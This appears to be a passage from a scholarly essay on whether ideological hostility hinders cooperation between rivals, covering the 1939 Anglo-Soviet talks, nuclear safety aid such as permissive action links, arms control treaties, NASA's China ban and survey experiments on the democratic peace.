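Christensen and Snyder's evidence about Stalin is strong. He said in March 1939 that the democracies were stronger than Germany, and warned that the Soviet Union would not take risks for other countries' benefit. One of his generals, back from the Spanish Civil War, had persuaded him that massed tanks could not break through quickly. When France collapsed in 1940, according to Nikita Khrushchev's memoirs, Stalin asked his colleagues, "Couldn't they put up any resistance at all?" Christensen and Snyder think that if he had known how fast France would fall, he would probably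 have attacked Germany at the same time, as Russia did in 1914.

French behaviour at Munich is also hard to attribute to anti-communism. To defeat Czechoslovakia's 34 divisions, Hitler would have had to use most of his army, leaving eight divisions in the west, where Germany had 517 bunkers. A year later, when France did declare war, Germany had 35 divisions and 11,283 bunkers there. France thus went to war only after its odds had worsened. Christensen and Snyder attribute the change to Britain, which offered no help in 1938 but was preparing to send an army in 1939. Fear of bombing also mattered at Munich. R. W. Johnson writes that the French readily believed exaggerated reports of German air strength, when Germany had only 378 fully trained bomber crews in August 1938.

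But beliefs about defence were sometimes an excuse. During the Munich crisis the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that attacking Germany would be "a modernized Somme", but told the British that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder concede that the desire to pass the buck drove such estimates. Their theory therefore explains how governments justified standing aside better than why they wanted to. Communism was probably not the reason in this case, since Gamelin was trying to draw Britain into the war.

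A difference in French domestic politics also weakens the comparison with 1914. The tsar, unlike Stalin, had no mass party in France, and the alliance with him had helped French conservatives, whereas an alliance with Stalin seemed likely to help their enemies. Christensen and Snyder judge that France was only a little further from Stalin ideologically than it had been from the tsar, but on Haas's theory the domestic difference is important even if the ideological distance was similar.

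### Chamberlain's two doubts

The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told the House of Commons that he welcomed the cooperation of any country, whatever its internal system of government. In a letter to his sister Ida on 26 March 1939, he confessed to "the most profound distrust of Russia". He had "no belief whatever in her ability to maintain an effective offensive", and he thought her motives had "little connection with our ideas of liberty". He wrote that several smaller states, notably Poland, Romania and Finland, hated and suspected Russia.

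In the letter, Chamberlain objects to Soviet values and, separately, doubts the strength of the Soviet army. A weak army would make an alliance less valuable even if the partner were honest. He had grounds for doubt, because Stalin had executed or imprisoned thousands of officers in 1937 and 1938, including three of his five marshals. The Red Army's dismal start against Finland in the winter of 1939–40 suggests that his doubts were reasonable.

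They do not fully explain his policy, though. Carley reports that the British and French military attachés in Moscow thought the Red Army was recovering and would be a serious obstacle to any invader. The Soviet Union could mobilise 100 divisions immediately, while Britain could send two to France in the first weeks of a war. By May even the Imperial General Staff, the leadership of the British army, conceded that the Soviet Union was an ally worth having. *La Russie dispose de 100 divisions*, a chapter from the French edition of Carley's book on the talks, adds that Britain and France had no immediate plans to attack Germany themselves, so it was odd to demand that the Russians do so. Carley concludes that Chamberlain used any argument he could find to avoid the alliance.

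Carley is one of Chamberlain's harshest critics, but Britain's offer of 24 May supports his view. By then most of the cabinet wanted a pact. Chamberlain gave way reluctantly and had the offer tied to Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant. He privately called this link "most ingenious" because it gave the alliance "a temporary character" and would let Britain revise its relations with the Soviet Union later. Hucker notes that Louise Grace Shaw calls the link deliberate sabotage, while Keith Neilson thinks it made the alliance more acceptable to British opponents of the Soviet Union. On either reading, hostility to the Soviet Union weakened the offer.

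### Poland's refusal and Stalin's price

Even a British prime minister more willing to work with the Soviet Union would have needed Poland's cooperation. The Soviet Union had no border with Germany, so its army could reach the Germans only through Poland or Romania. The Spectator's *1939 Cabinet Papers* recounts that in March 1939 Poland vetoed a proposed joint declaration with Britain, France and the Soviet Union. In August Poland refused to let Soviet troops cross its territory, and the military talks between the other three countries broke down.

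The Polish government was strongly anti-communist, but it had other reasons to refuse entry to Soviet troops. Russian emperors had ruled Warsaw for most of the nineteenth century, and almost any Polish government would have worried that a Russian army, once invited in, would stay. Christensen and Snyder doubt that geography was decisive, because Stalin had a border with Germany after September 1939 and still did not fight. But by then he had a treaty with Hitler and a share of Poland, so his inaction is weak evidence of what he would have done as an ally of the West.

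The Soviet Union also wanted to guarantee the Baltic states whether or not they asked. It proposed to cover "indirect aggression", which could include a change of government or policy in Germany's favour and might have given Moscow a pretext to intervene in its neighbours. The historian P. M. H. Bell thinks the talks could never have succeeded, because an agreement required Britain to accept a Soviet sphere of influence in eastern Europe, which it would not do. This resembles Fearon's commitment problem. Stalin could promise to respect his neighbours' independence, but nobody could make him keep the promise once his troops were there. He annexed all three Baltic states in 1940.

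Hucker disagrees with Bell and argues that an alliance was possible between mid-April and early June, when public pressure in Britain was at its height and Soviet demands had not yet grown. William Strang, whom Britain sent to Moscow in June, found the Soviet government convinced that it need only stand firm until public opinion forced the British cabinet to give in. Molotov had read the British press and expected Britain to accept his terms. Public pressure therefore pushed Chamberlain towards a deal but also encouraged the Soviet government to ask for more.

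Soviet leaders had their own reasons for distrust. In April, The Spectator (1939) described the "profound indignation and humiliation" that Munich had caused in the Soviet Union. Litvinov expected Chamberlain to keep making concessions to Hitler. If he was right, a Soviet government that agreed to resist Germany might have to fight alone.

Stalin's eventual pact with Hitler is hard to explain by ideology alone, because hatred of communism was central to the Nazi programme. Hitler could offer him territory and a period of peace, while an alliance with Britain and France would probably have meant war. Soviet doctrine may still have influenced Stalin by leading him to expect a long war in the west from which the Soviet Union could profit. Lenin had taught that capitalist powers would fight one another over markets and colonies, and Christensen and Snyder count this belief among the main assumptions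 behind Stalin's diplomacy.

### Leaders who faced the same threat

Winston Churchill, then a Conservative backbencher, wanted an alliance with Moscow, although he was assessing the same German and Soviet military strength as Chamberlain. Their disagreement is often presented as one between pragmatism and ideology. Churchill had been the fiercer anti-communist, and in 1919 he was the British minister keenest on military intervention against the Bolsheviks. If dislike of communism had determined their positions on the alliance, he should have opposed it more strongly than Chamberlain did.

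Churchill had also doubted Soviet strength. A note from the 1930s, reproduced by the International Churchill Society (2024), records that a book about Russia had seriously shaken his confidence in the country. He suggested that the government collect all the available evidence to determine whether Russia was "an ally worth having or not". He and Chamberlain differed more over Hitler than over communism. By 1939 Churchill thought that Britain could not help eastern Europe without Russia, and that Germany was by far the greater danger. Chamberlain still hoped for a settlement with Germany or Italy that a Soviet alliance would have spoiled.

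Chamberlain's sister Hilda seems to have understood how much depended on him. She wrote to him in June that Eden or Churchill could have brought back an alliance "in a very short time", though only on the terms he had been trying to avoid.

French parties fit Haas's theory better, since most of the opposition to the alliance came from the right. One exception was the conservative deputy Henri de Kérillis, who insisted that France could keep its promises to eastern Europe only with Soviet help. A Soviet diplomat called such people "white crows". Conservatives could therefore rank Germany as the greater threat, but the rarity of those who did suggests that ideology made it harder.

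Disagreement between political parties does not prove that ideology was the cause, because parties also represent different economic interests. Narizny's *The Political Economy of Alignment* finds that British parties consistently took opposing positions on ties with the European great powers before both world wars, and traces these positions to the economic interests of each party's supporters. If this is right, some of what looks like ideological division in Britain was a conflict over whose trade and taxes would suffer. This explains less about the split between Churchill and Chamberlain, who belonged to the same party.

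Ordinary conservatives seem to have objected much less than their leaders. Carley cites a poll from April 1939 in which 87% of respondents favoured an alliance with France and the Soviet Union and 7% opposed it. The parties in Chamberlain's government had won about 53% of the vote in 1935. Even if the 13% who did not favour the alliance had all voted for those parties, about three-quarters of the government's voters would have favoured it. Polling was new and crude, but the margin is hard to dismiss.

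### Whether a different Russia would have done better

Britain would probably have been somewhat reluctant to ally even with a democratic Russia as powerful as the Soviet Union. France was a fellow democracy whose survival Britain considered vital, yet until early 1939 Britain was unwilling to promise it a large army and planned to leave as much of a war on the continent as possible to others. Britain had also kept its commitments limited before 1914, when its partners were France and tsarist Russia.

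Chamberlain's doubts about Soviet military strength can't explain why he moved so much faster to support weaker states than to ally with the Soviet Union. He gave Poland a guarantee just over two weeks after the Germans entered Prague, although Poland had joined in the partition of Czechoslovakia after Munich and British military chiefs did not think they could save it. He gave guarantees to Romania and Greece in April. Poland was not a liberal democracy, so an objection to dictatorship in general can't explain the difference either. That leaves communism, or the suspicion that came with it, as a likely part of the explanation.

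The comparison is imperfect, since a guarantee to Poland was less likely than a Soviet alliance to alarm Japan, Spain and Italy, whose goodwill Chamberlain wanted. The formal treaty with Poland also took until 25 August, according to *The British War Blue Book*, two days after the Nazi-Soviet pact. In the meantime, though, Poland had a public promise of British support, which the Soviet Union did not have.

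Hostility to communism seems to account for much of the delay in April and May, and for the escape clause in the British offer. It probably also affected the choice of envoys. Britain sent Strang, a little-known official, instead of a minister, and in August its military delegation travelled by slow boat with instructions not to hurry. A friendlier government might well have signed a political pact in May, before the Soviet terms hardened. Ideology explains much less about why France would not fight for the Czechs, why Poland kept the Red Army out, or why Stalin preferred Hitler's offer. Even a pact signed in May might have failed when the generals met, because Poland would still have refused to let the Red Army in.

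### The alliance of 1941

Germany attacked the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. Churchill, by then prime minister, promised help the same evening and said he would take back nothing he had said against communism. On 12 July Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to support each other and not to make a separate peace.

The Soviet regime had become no more attractive since 1939, having made a pact with Hitler, invaded Finland and annexed the Baltic states. British planners thought the Red Army might collapse within weeks, an estimate hardly better than Chamberlain's. Neither closer values nor greater confidence in the Soviet Union can explain the change in British policy.

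By the time Britain and the Soviet Union became allies in 1941, both were already at war with Germany. France had fallen, so Britain had no other great power fighting beside it, and Stalin could no longer stay out of the war. In 1939, an alliance might have dragged Britain into a war that Chamberlain still hoped to avoid, but in 1941 it added little danger. The Red Army also no longer needed Polish permission to cross Poland to fight the Germans, who were already on Soviet soil.

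Britain also had a different prime minister, so it is impossible to say how much difference the new situation made by itself. Chamberlain, who had died in November 1940, might have hesitated longer than Churchill did, but it is hard to imagine him refusing the help of a country that was fighting most of the German army.

The dispute over territory continued after Britain and the Soviet Union became allies. In December 1941 Stalin asked Britain to recognise the borders he had gained through his pact with Hitler, and the alliance treaty of May 1942 left the question out. In a lecture on Churchill and Russia, the historian Martin Gilbert treats Russia's claim to territory in return for helping to defeat Germany as the same problem in both world wars. The tsar had also asked for a reward, and Britain and France promised him Constantinople in 1915. But Constantinople belonged to an enemy, while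 Stalin wanted land he had taken from countries with which Britain had no quarrel.

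## Nuclear safety aid and arms control between ideological enemies

After 1945 the United States and the Soviet Union no longer had a common enemy. Their greatest shared danger was the nuclear weapons they aimed at each other, since a false alarm, a rogue officer or a stolen warhead could start a war that neither government wanted. Because they had no third state to resist, nuclear safety is a more direct test of whether values affect cooperation than the alliances of the 1930s.

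### A lock for an enemy's weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that interrupts the circuits that arm a nuclear weapon. Soldiers with custody of the warhead can't set it off until someone higher up sends them the code. American engineers developed the first PALs around 1960, when a few American guards in Europe watched over bombs already loaded on allied aircraft. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who had seen those bases, was among those who pressed for the locks, and President Kennedy ordered them for weapons in Europe in June 1962. Early versions were fairly simple combination locks, but later ones sit deep inside the warhead and can disable it after several wrong codes.

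Permissive action links (PALs) prevent misuse by people, while other features protect against fires and crashes. One of these is one-point safety, which means that the weapon produces no significant nuclear yield if its explosive goes off at any single point.

A Soviet missile fired without orders would probably have landed on the United States or one of its allies, so locks on Soviet weapons protected Americans, whatever they thought of communism. But a government that trusts its locks can give weapons to more units and keep them readier to fire, which makes them more useful in war. Explaining a modern permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear weapon, can also reveal how the warhead around it works. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats PALs as a precedent for AI and similarly warns about advancing a rival's capabilities.

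### Ding's four cases

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding used archives and 20 interviews to compare four occasions when the United States considered sharing nuclear safety technology. It shared the technology in two cases and refused in the other two.

In 1961–63, the years of the Berlin Wall and the Cuban missile crisis, the United States shared the basic idea of permissive action links (PALs) with the Soviet Union. In December 1962, two months after the crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, described the new safeguards publicly at an arms control conference in Michigan. Soviet engineers could build their own version from the idea, so neither country had to show the other a warhead.

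The United States withheld complex devices from China in 1990–99 and from Pakistan in 1998–2003. In 1994–2007, it shared complex methods of protecting warheads with Russia.

Ding argues that engineers can share a simple idea without having worked together before, but that complex devices require tacit knowledge, the skill that engineers gain by practice and can't fully write down. A modern lock has to suit the recipient's own warhead, so the two sides' engineers must talk at length about designs that both want to keep secret. They will do so only if they have worked together long enough to trust each other.

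| Recipient | What was at stake | Ties between weapons engineers | Political relations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic idea | Very weak | Hostile | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex devices | Recent and limited | Poor, then mixed | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Very weak | Poor, then close | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex methods | Strong | Good, then cooling | Shared |

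The Soviet case is the strongest evidence against the view that hostility to a regime prevents safety cooperation, although giving a speech in Michigan required very little of the United States. Either technical ties or political relations could explain the difference between the Russian and Chinese cases, because both were better with Russia.

Pakistan's case helps separate the two explanations. The United States imposed sanctions after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 and added more after a military coup in 1999. It lifted most of them after the attacks of September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times in 2007 that Washington then spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. It still did not share PALs. The Pakistanis also feared that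 an American lock might contain a hidden switch to disable their weapons. Friendlier relations brought more aid but not the locks, as Ding's theory would predict.

The law was also an obstacle. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the five recognised nuclear powers, which include China but not Pakistan, from helping any other country make or acquire nuclear weapons.

### Whether politics kept the engineers apart

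Ding's explanation does not account for why American and Chinese engineers had not built enough trust by the 1990s. If Americans avoided Chinese laboratories because they objected to the Chinese government, their values partly caused the technical obstacle.

There is good reason to suspect that states withhold safety cooperation from rivals because of their values or form of government. Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more, when they crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. In February 1990 Congress suspended nuclear exports to China. The president could lift the suspension by reporting progress on political reform or by finding that lifting it was in the national interest, but nuclear exports also required assurances that China was not helping other countries acquire nuclear weapons. American officials feared being seen to help China with its own weapons.

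But China had first asked for PALs years earlier. Hecker recounts that Agnew, by then a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen, and his hosts asked him to take home a request for help with the locks. Officials at the US Department of Energy, which runs the weapons laboratories, refused because they said the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. The legal argument also looks weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear states from emerging, and the treaty counts any country that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, as China did in 1964, as an existing one.

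The refusal can't have been a response to Tiananmen. In the 1980s the United States was selling China some arms because both countries feared the Soviet Union. A general dislike of communism had not prevented those sales, so it alone is unlikely to explain the refusal of a safety device.

France, on the other hand, did get help. In *The Covert French Connection* (1989), the political scientist Richard Ullman reported that the United States had secretly advised France on its nuclear weapons since the early 1970s. American scientists listened to French ideas and indicated which ones were wrong, a method called negative guidance, so that they didn't have to hand over designs. American officials thus found a way around legal and technical obstacles to helping a democratic ally. Shared values may have made them more willing to look for one. But France was also a treaty ally, and its missiles threatened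 only Moscow, while Chinese missiles might one day threaten American cities.

Hecker's account suggests that the Tiananmen crackdown delayed contact between American and Chinese weapons scientists but did not end it. John Hopkins, who led the weapons programme at Los Alamos, had to postpone a trip to Lop Nur in 1989. He went in June 1990, and his Chinese hosts showed his party several of their weapons sites. Three of the five visitors worked in foreign intelligence, and the Chinese knew it. Yanliang Pan writes in The Foreign Service Journal that what American visitors learned about the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons. Americans were evidently willing to deal with the regime a year after the killings when they had something to gain.

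The United States found it harder to reciprocate. In February 1994 Chinese weapons scientists toured the three American weapons laboratories. They asked to see the Nevada test site, as Hopkins had seen China's, but the Department of Energy refused.

Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, visited China's main weapons laboratory that October. He and his colleagues had concluded that China relied on strict procedures rather than warhead design for safety. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety and used explosives that could go off too easily. His hosts were particularly interested in working with the Americans on these problems. The Americans also suspected that Russia might already have helped China with PALs, in which case the American refusal had protected very little.

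Hecker's visit also shows why safety help made officials nervous. The Chinese told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. They carried out a test at Lop Nur that same week without telling him. Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher whose history of the Chinese programme Hecker cites, found that the test was meant to demonstrate principles for more advanced warheads, a step that later made missiles with several warheads possible. China did not claim a successful test with safer explosives until July 1996. The same designers and tests served both safety and warhead development, so an American who helped with safety could easily have helped China develop more advanced warheads too.

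Hecker proposed four areas for cooperation, including weapons safety. The State Department approved only nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards (measures to account for nuclear material and prevent its diversion). Officials from six agencies supervised the programme. Hecker writes that most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programmes of Pakistan and North Korea. These objections concerned China's conduct rather than one-party rule. Because of them, the American scientists lost the close ties they had built with Chinese weapons designers.

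Politics helped decide whether engineers could build trust, so Ding's variable is partly political. But by 1994, fear of spying and proliferation seems to have been a larger part of that politics than hostility to the regime.

The same laboratories had much more freedom to work with Russia. The need there was urgent because the collapse of the Soviet Union had left a huge arsenal in a country that could barely pay its guards. Russia also had less to learn than China did, so a leak to its scientists would have done the United States less harm. According to Hecker, the Soviet Union had conducted 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, while China had conducted about 45.

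American officials may also have trusted Russia more because it was trying to become a democracy. But the technical ties had begun under communist rule. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The scientists still trusted each other when their governments ended most of their nuclear security work in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea. Vladimir Putin had dominated Russian politics since 2000, so the immediate cause was Russia's actions rather than a change in how it was governed.

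### The Cox Report

The American programme with China's weapons laboratories ended in 1999. In 1998, the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether two American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. That October, the committee widened its inquiry to the American nuclear laboratories. In 1995, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a modern American submarine warhead, and some information about several other American warheads. The Cox Report concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

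A group of Stanford scholars found some of the report's facts wrong and several conclusions unwarranted. An official panel under Admiral David Jeremiah judged that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these had probably sped up its work. The panel thought China had more likely used them to inform its own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged the government to assess the value of scientific contacts for safety and control before ending them.

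Hecker thinks Congress ignored this advice, and he blames the report for the collapse of the exchanges. But he ran Los Alamos for most of the relevant period and had his own reputation to defend, so the Jeremiah panel's findings are more useful here. They suggest that the fear of leaks had a real basis, even if Cox's committee exaggerated what China had gained.

China, however, was the side that formally broke off contact, cutting all ties with the U.S. Energy Department's laboratories for several years. By late 2003 relations had improved so much that Secretary of State Colin Powell called them the best since Nixon's first visit. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, wrote to China offering to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, the head of Chinese weapons research, would agree only if the American letter stated that the earlier cooperation had been legal and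 mutually beneficial.

Brooks could get his colleagues in the Bush administration to agree to the word "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". The sentence would have revealed no secrets and required no inspections, but it would have contradicted the Cox Report, and Cox was still well regarded among Republicans. Hecker's Chinese contacts told him that many people in China believed the report, and that the pioneers of the weapons programme felt humiliated when even friends and relatives thought they had relied on theft. Both governments objected to protect reputations at home, not because of the other's political system.

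The United States and China continued to cooperate on civilian sites. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, they improved security at 11 Chinese facilities that held radioactive material and moved other dangerous sources to safer places. China's political system was the same whether Americans were visiting a civilian institute or a weapons laboratory, but the work differed in how much each side could learn from the other and how embarrassing it was.

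### Two treaties

A government loses little military power by sharing a safety device but more by signing a treaty that limits its weapons, so hostility might be expected to obstruct arms treaties more than safety aid.

In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy gave a speech in favour of peace with the Soviet Union in which he called communism "profoundly repugnant". Ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Fallout from such tests endangered people in all three countries.

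The treaty allowed underground tests. The United States thought it needed inspectors to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes, and asked for at least seven visits a year. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered no more than three. Instruments outside a country could detect tests in the air much more easily. The negotiators banned only the tests they could monitor from a distance, as the inspection trade-off would predict.

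When China exploded its first bomb in 1964, it called the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", in a statement that Pan quotes, and accused the signatories of trying to preserve their nuclear monopoly. France, a democracy and an American ally, also refused to sign. France and China had very different governments, but both were at an early stage of building their arsenals and wanted to keep testing above ground, while the United States and the Soviet Union had already carried out hundreds of tests. The countries' positions on the treaty followed their stage of nuclear development more closely than their ideology.

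Kennedy hoped that a test ban would also make it harder for China to get the bomb, and Khrushchev had his own quarrel with Beijing. The treaty was partly directed against China, so it is not purely an example of safety cooperation. It still gives little support to the view that ideological closeness makes cooperation easier, since the Soviet Union sided with two capitalist powers against another communist one.

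President Reagan was more hostile to the Soviet Union than Kennedy had been. In November 1981 he proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Some of his officials expected Moscow to reject the offer, so it doesn't prove that he wanted a deal. He did not withdraw it when he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in March 1983. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. But in December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them.

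Gorbachev's reforms probably helped, as Haas's theory implies, but in 1987 the Soviet Union was still a one-party state, and its first competitive national elections were more than a year away. Reagan publicly withdrew the phrase "evil empire" only in 1988, when he told a reporter in Moscow that he had been talking about "another time, another era". The treaty had already been signed by then, so the negotiations may have partly caused his improved opinion.

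Reagan's reputation also made it easier for him to sign the treaty, because few senators could plausibly accuse him of being soft on communism. The Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5. A leader's open hostility to a regime can make an agreement with it easier to defend at home.

### NASA and China

Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from nearly all bilateral work with China through the Wolf Amendment. Kennedy and Reagan, by contrast, both sought cooperation with the Soviet Union, and American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit in 1975.

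In the May 2011 statement described earlier, Wolf put China's growing power before its values. He first discussed American leadership in space, the ultimate "high ground", and warned that the next flag on the moon might be Chinese. He raised religious persecution only after complaining about China's army, spying and arms sales. At a House hearing on Chinese espionage that November, he emphasised the army and spying.

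Congress and the White House were also quarrelling. *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) gives both sides of the debate about the ban. Dan Hart, a space industry veteran who wants to repeal it, cites Charles Bolden, NASA's administrator at the time, who recalled that Wolf was angry about Bolden's trip to China and told him "he was going to make us pay". Dean Cheng, an analyst who wants to keep the ban, writes that Bolden had refused to brief Congress on his visits. Wolf might have been less determined to legislate if NASA had kept him informed, even with the same Chinese government in power.

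The ban still permits some important safety measures. It covers only NASA, the White House science office and the National Space Council, and it allows meetings that include other countries. The US military, which tracks objects in orbit, regularly warns China when satellites might collide. Debris from such a collision would threaten American satellites too, and a warning reveals little. Cheng uses examples like this to argue that the ban is narrow.

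Rescuing astronauts is harder. The United States and China have both promised to help any astronaut in distress. But Hart points out that a Chinese astronaut could not supply oxygen to an American without the right connector and pressure settings. Engineers would have to work those out in advance. Americans and Soviets did so for the 1975 docking, when their spacecraft used different air pressures and the astronauts needed a special module to pass between them. Much as with PALs, a government can send a simple warning to a country whose engineers it hardly knows, but it can't arrange a complicated rescue with one.

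Hart argues that the ban has neither improved human rights in China nor slowed its space programme, and that it strengthened China's resolve to build its own space station. Cheng replies that China's behaviour should improve before cooperation begins, because past hopes that contact would improve it were too optimistic. But if the ban was meant to avoid rewarding a government that jails bishops, it could succeed without changing China.

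Wolf left Congress in January 2015, but the ban remained. Congress renewed it in a spending bill that passed the House 397 to 28 and became law on 23 January 2026, according to Kiraly and Koeppel's *NASA is funded. Now what?* (2026). Wolf's convictions are unlikely to explain such a large majority. A NASA bill that a Senate committee approved in March would also bar cooperation with China, and Jalopnik's *Senate Lays Out Its Biggest Plans For NASA In Years* (2026) notes that it names no other country. Like Wolf's original clause, the bill omits Russia, which was by then four years into a full-scale war in Ukraine. This suggests that authoritarian rule was not the main objection.

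The restrictions may soon extend well beyond space. According to Global Times' *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Post, a proposed White House rule would in effect apply the Wolf Amendment to all federally funded science. After a delay, it was due to take effect in December 2026. The Post analysed 50,000 of the public comments on the rule and found about 88% negative. In February 2026 two senior Republicans asked NASA and the FBI to investigate whether a research paper with Stanford and Chinese authors had broken the existing ban, because it acknowledged NASA funding. IANS's *US lawmakers seek NASA, FBI investigation into China-linked research* (2026) reports that they were following up a congressional report on how China gains access to Energy Department-funded research.

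### Nuclear security contacts up to 2026

In 1981, the United States began helping China build a civilian nuclear safety regulator almost from nothing. Chinese specialists spent months or years training in American laboratories and at the US regulator, then took senior jobs at home. According to Pan, the United States helped because it believed that a nuclear accident anywhere is an accident everywhere. In 2011 the two governments agreed to build a nuclear security training centre near Beijing, which opened in 2016.

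The United States heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China in 2018, citing technology theft and the risk that China would put civilian equipment to military use. Chinese hackers had broken into Westinghouse, an American reactor company, while the company was negotiating to share technology legally. American officials also feared that China would use floating nuclear power plants to strengthen its navy in disputed seas. The Communist Party had ruled throughout the decades of cooperation, so its rule alone cannot explain the change. China had become far richer and better armed, and Pan writes that the military concerns had begun to outweigh the perceived benefits of cooperation. China's politics had also become more repressive under Xi Jinping, which may have made those concerns seem more serious.

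Experts outside government continued some of the work. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, partly on protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. According to Hecker, the workshops took place in Beijing because China had severely restricted its participants' foreign travel after 2013. Both sides reported what they learned to their governments. Hecker also writes that he compared notes with Chinese weapons scientists after each of his trips to North Korea's nuclear sites between 2004 and 2010, since they had almost no access to the sites themselves.

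By July 2026, Hecker considered the two countries' military and technical cooperation on nuclear matters "essentially nonexistent". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, likewise reported that strategic competition had derailed official engagement on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). On 28 and 29 July, NTI held a meeting of American and Chinese experts at the jointly built centre near Beijing, together with a Chinese arms control association and the state body that runs the centre. The group has met several times since 2018.

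Thorpe (2026), in a commentary for NTI, reports that the participants agreed that people must stay involved in all AI decisions at nuclear facilities and that militaries should not attack these facilities. They also discussed how to protect small modular reactors, whose extra security needs could cancel out much of their cost advantage. Thorpe thinks these meetings are useful because talking hurts officials politically when relations are bad, even if the subject is unrelated to the dispute. But the experts can't commit their governments to anything. Hecker cites a 2020 review by Brad Roberts of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, who found that similar dialogues had improved mutual understanding but had not lastingly changed policy or much reduced distrust.

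Official arms control has not filled the gap. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in early 2026, and China has refused to join three-way talks on a replacement. China publicly argues that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. It has perhaps 600 nuclear weapons, compared with roughly 5,200 in the United States and 5,450 in Russia, and it says that "one should not ask the restrained to do more".

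## What surveys, experiments and treaty data show

In the historical cases, a rival's regime rarely changed while everything else stayed the same. Survey researchers can vary the regime alone by describing an invented country as a democracy to some respondents and as a non-democracy to others, while keeping the rest of the description identical. Because they assign the versions at random, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the changed wording.

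### Attitudes to attacking a democracy

The best-known experiment of this kind is about war. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Tomz and Weeks asked roughly 1,270 Americans and 760 Britons whether they would support a military strike to stop a hypothetical country that was about to develop nuclear weapons. In both groups, support was a little over ten percentage points lower if the target was a democracy.

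Follow-up questions suggested two main reasons for the effect. Respondents thought a democracy with nuclear weapons would be less threatening than an autocracy, and that attacking it would be more immoral. Their expectations about a strike's drawbacks and its chances of success explained much less. The two reasons roughly match the distrust and distaste described earlier, so both seem to influence ordinary people. But the researchers randomised only the country's form of government, not respondents' beliefs about it. Someone who opposed the strike for another reason might have played down the threat afterwards to justify that answer. The total effect is therefore more certain than how much of it came from perceived threat and how much from morality.

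The moral result also applies only partly to safety cooperation, because a person who thinks it wrong to bomb a democracy can still see nothing wrong with sharing a reactor safety manual with a dictatorship.

Readers can imagine two countries differently even when the descriptions are identical. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) argue in *Separate but Unequal* that Americans who read the word "democracy" picture a mostly white population, and that this explains much of their reluctance to attack democracies. In their main experiment, they told only some respondents the country's racial make-up. If assumptions about race explained the reluctance, calling the country a democracy should have had a smaller effect on support for an attack among those respondents.

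Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, reanalysed the data and found that specifying a country's race barely weakened the effect of democracy. Democracy lowered support for a strike by 0.31 points on the survey's scale when the description left race out and by 0.25 points when it specified race, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Respondents were also not clearly less willing to attack a country with a white majority. A larger second survey came closer to supporting Rathbun and colleagues. The effect of democracy seemed weaker for a country with a non-white majority, but the result fell just short of statistical significance.

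Calling an imaginary country a democracy can still change what respondents assume about it in other ways. When other researchers asked people to guess unstated facts about the country, 16% thought a democracy was likely to be mostly white, compared with 6% for a non-democracy. Respondents may also assume that a democracy is an American ally or trading partner. If so, part of their apparent reaction to its form of government is a reaction to those assumed ties.

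The pattern may also be weaker in China. In a similar experiment, Chinese respondents did not distinguish between democracies and other states once they knew whether the United Nations had approved the use of force. Chinese citizens may object to American values without caring whether a foreign country holds elections.

### Hostile language and a common enemy

In a September 2026 letter criticising Amodei's language about China, Falcucci cited an unnamed study, which found that negative portrayals of an adversary make the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. The study is very probably Ghosn and Bayram's *The cost of dehumanization* (2025), which closely matches the description.

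Ghosn and Bayram asked Americans in October and November 2018 about cooperating with Iran against ISIS in Syria. All participants first read that the top US military officer and the director of the CIA thought such cooperation necessary. They then read about a fictional senator, John Ramsey, who had once opposed working with Iran but changed his mind after a security briefing. In one version, Ramsey had said that the United States should not cooperate with Iran under any circumstances. In the other, he had said that a "messianic apocalyptic cult" ran Iran and that any agreement with it was like an agreement with the devil. The researchers also varied his party.

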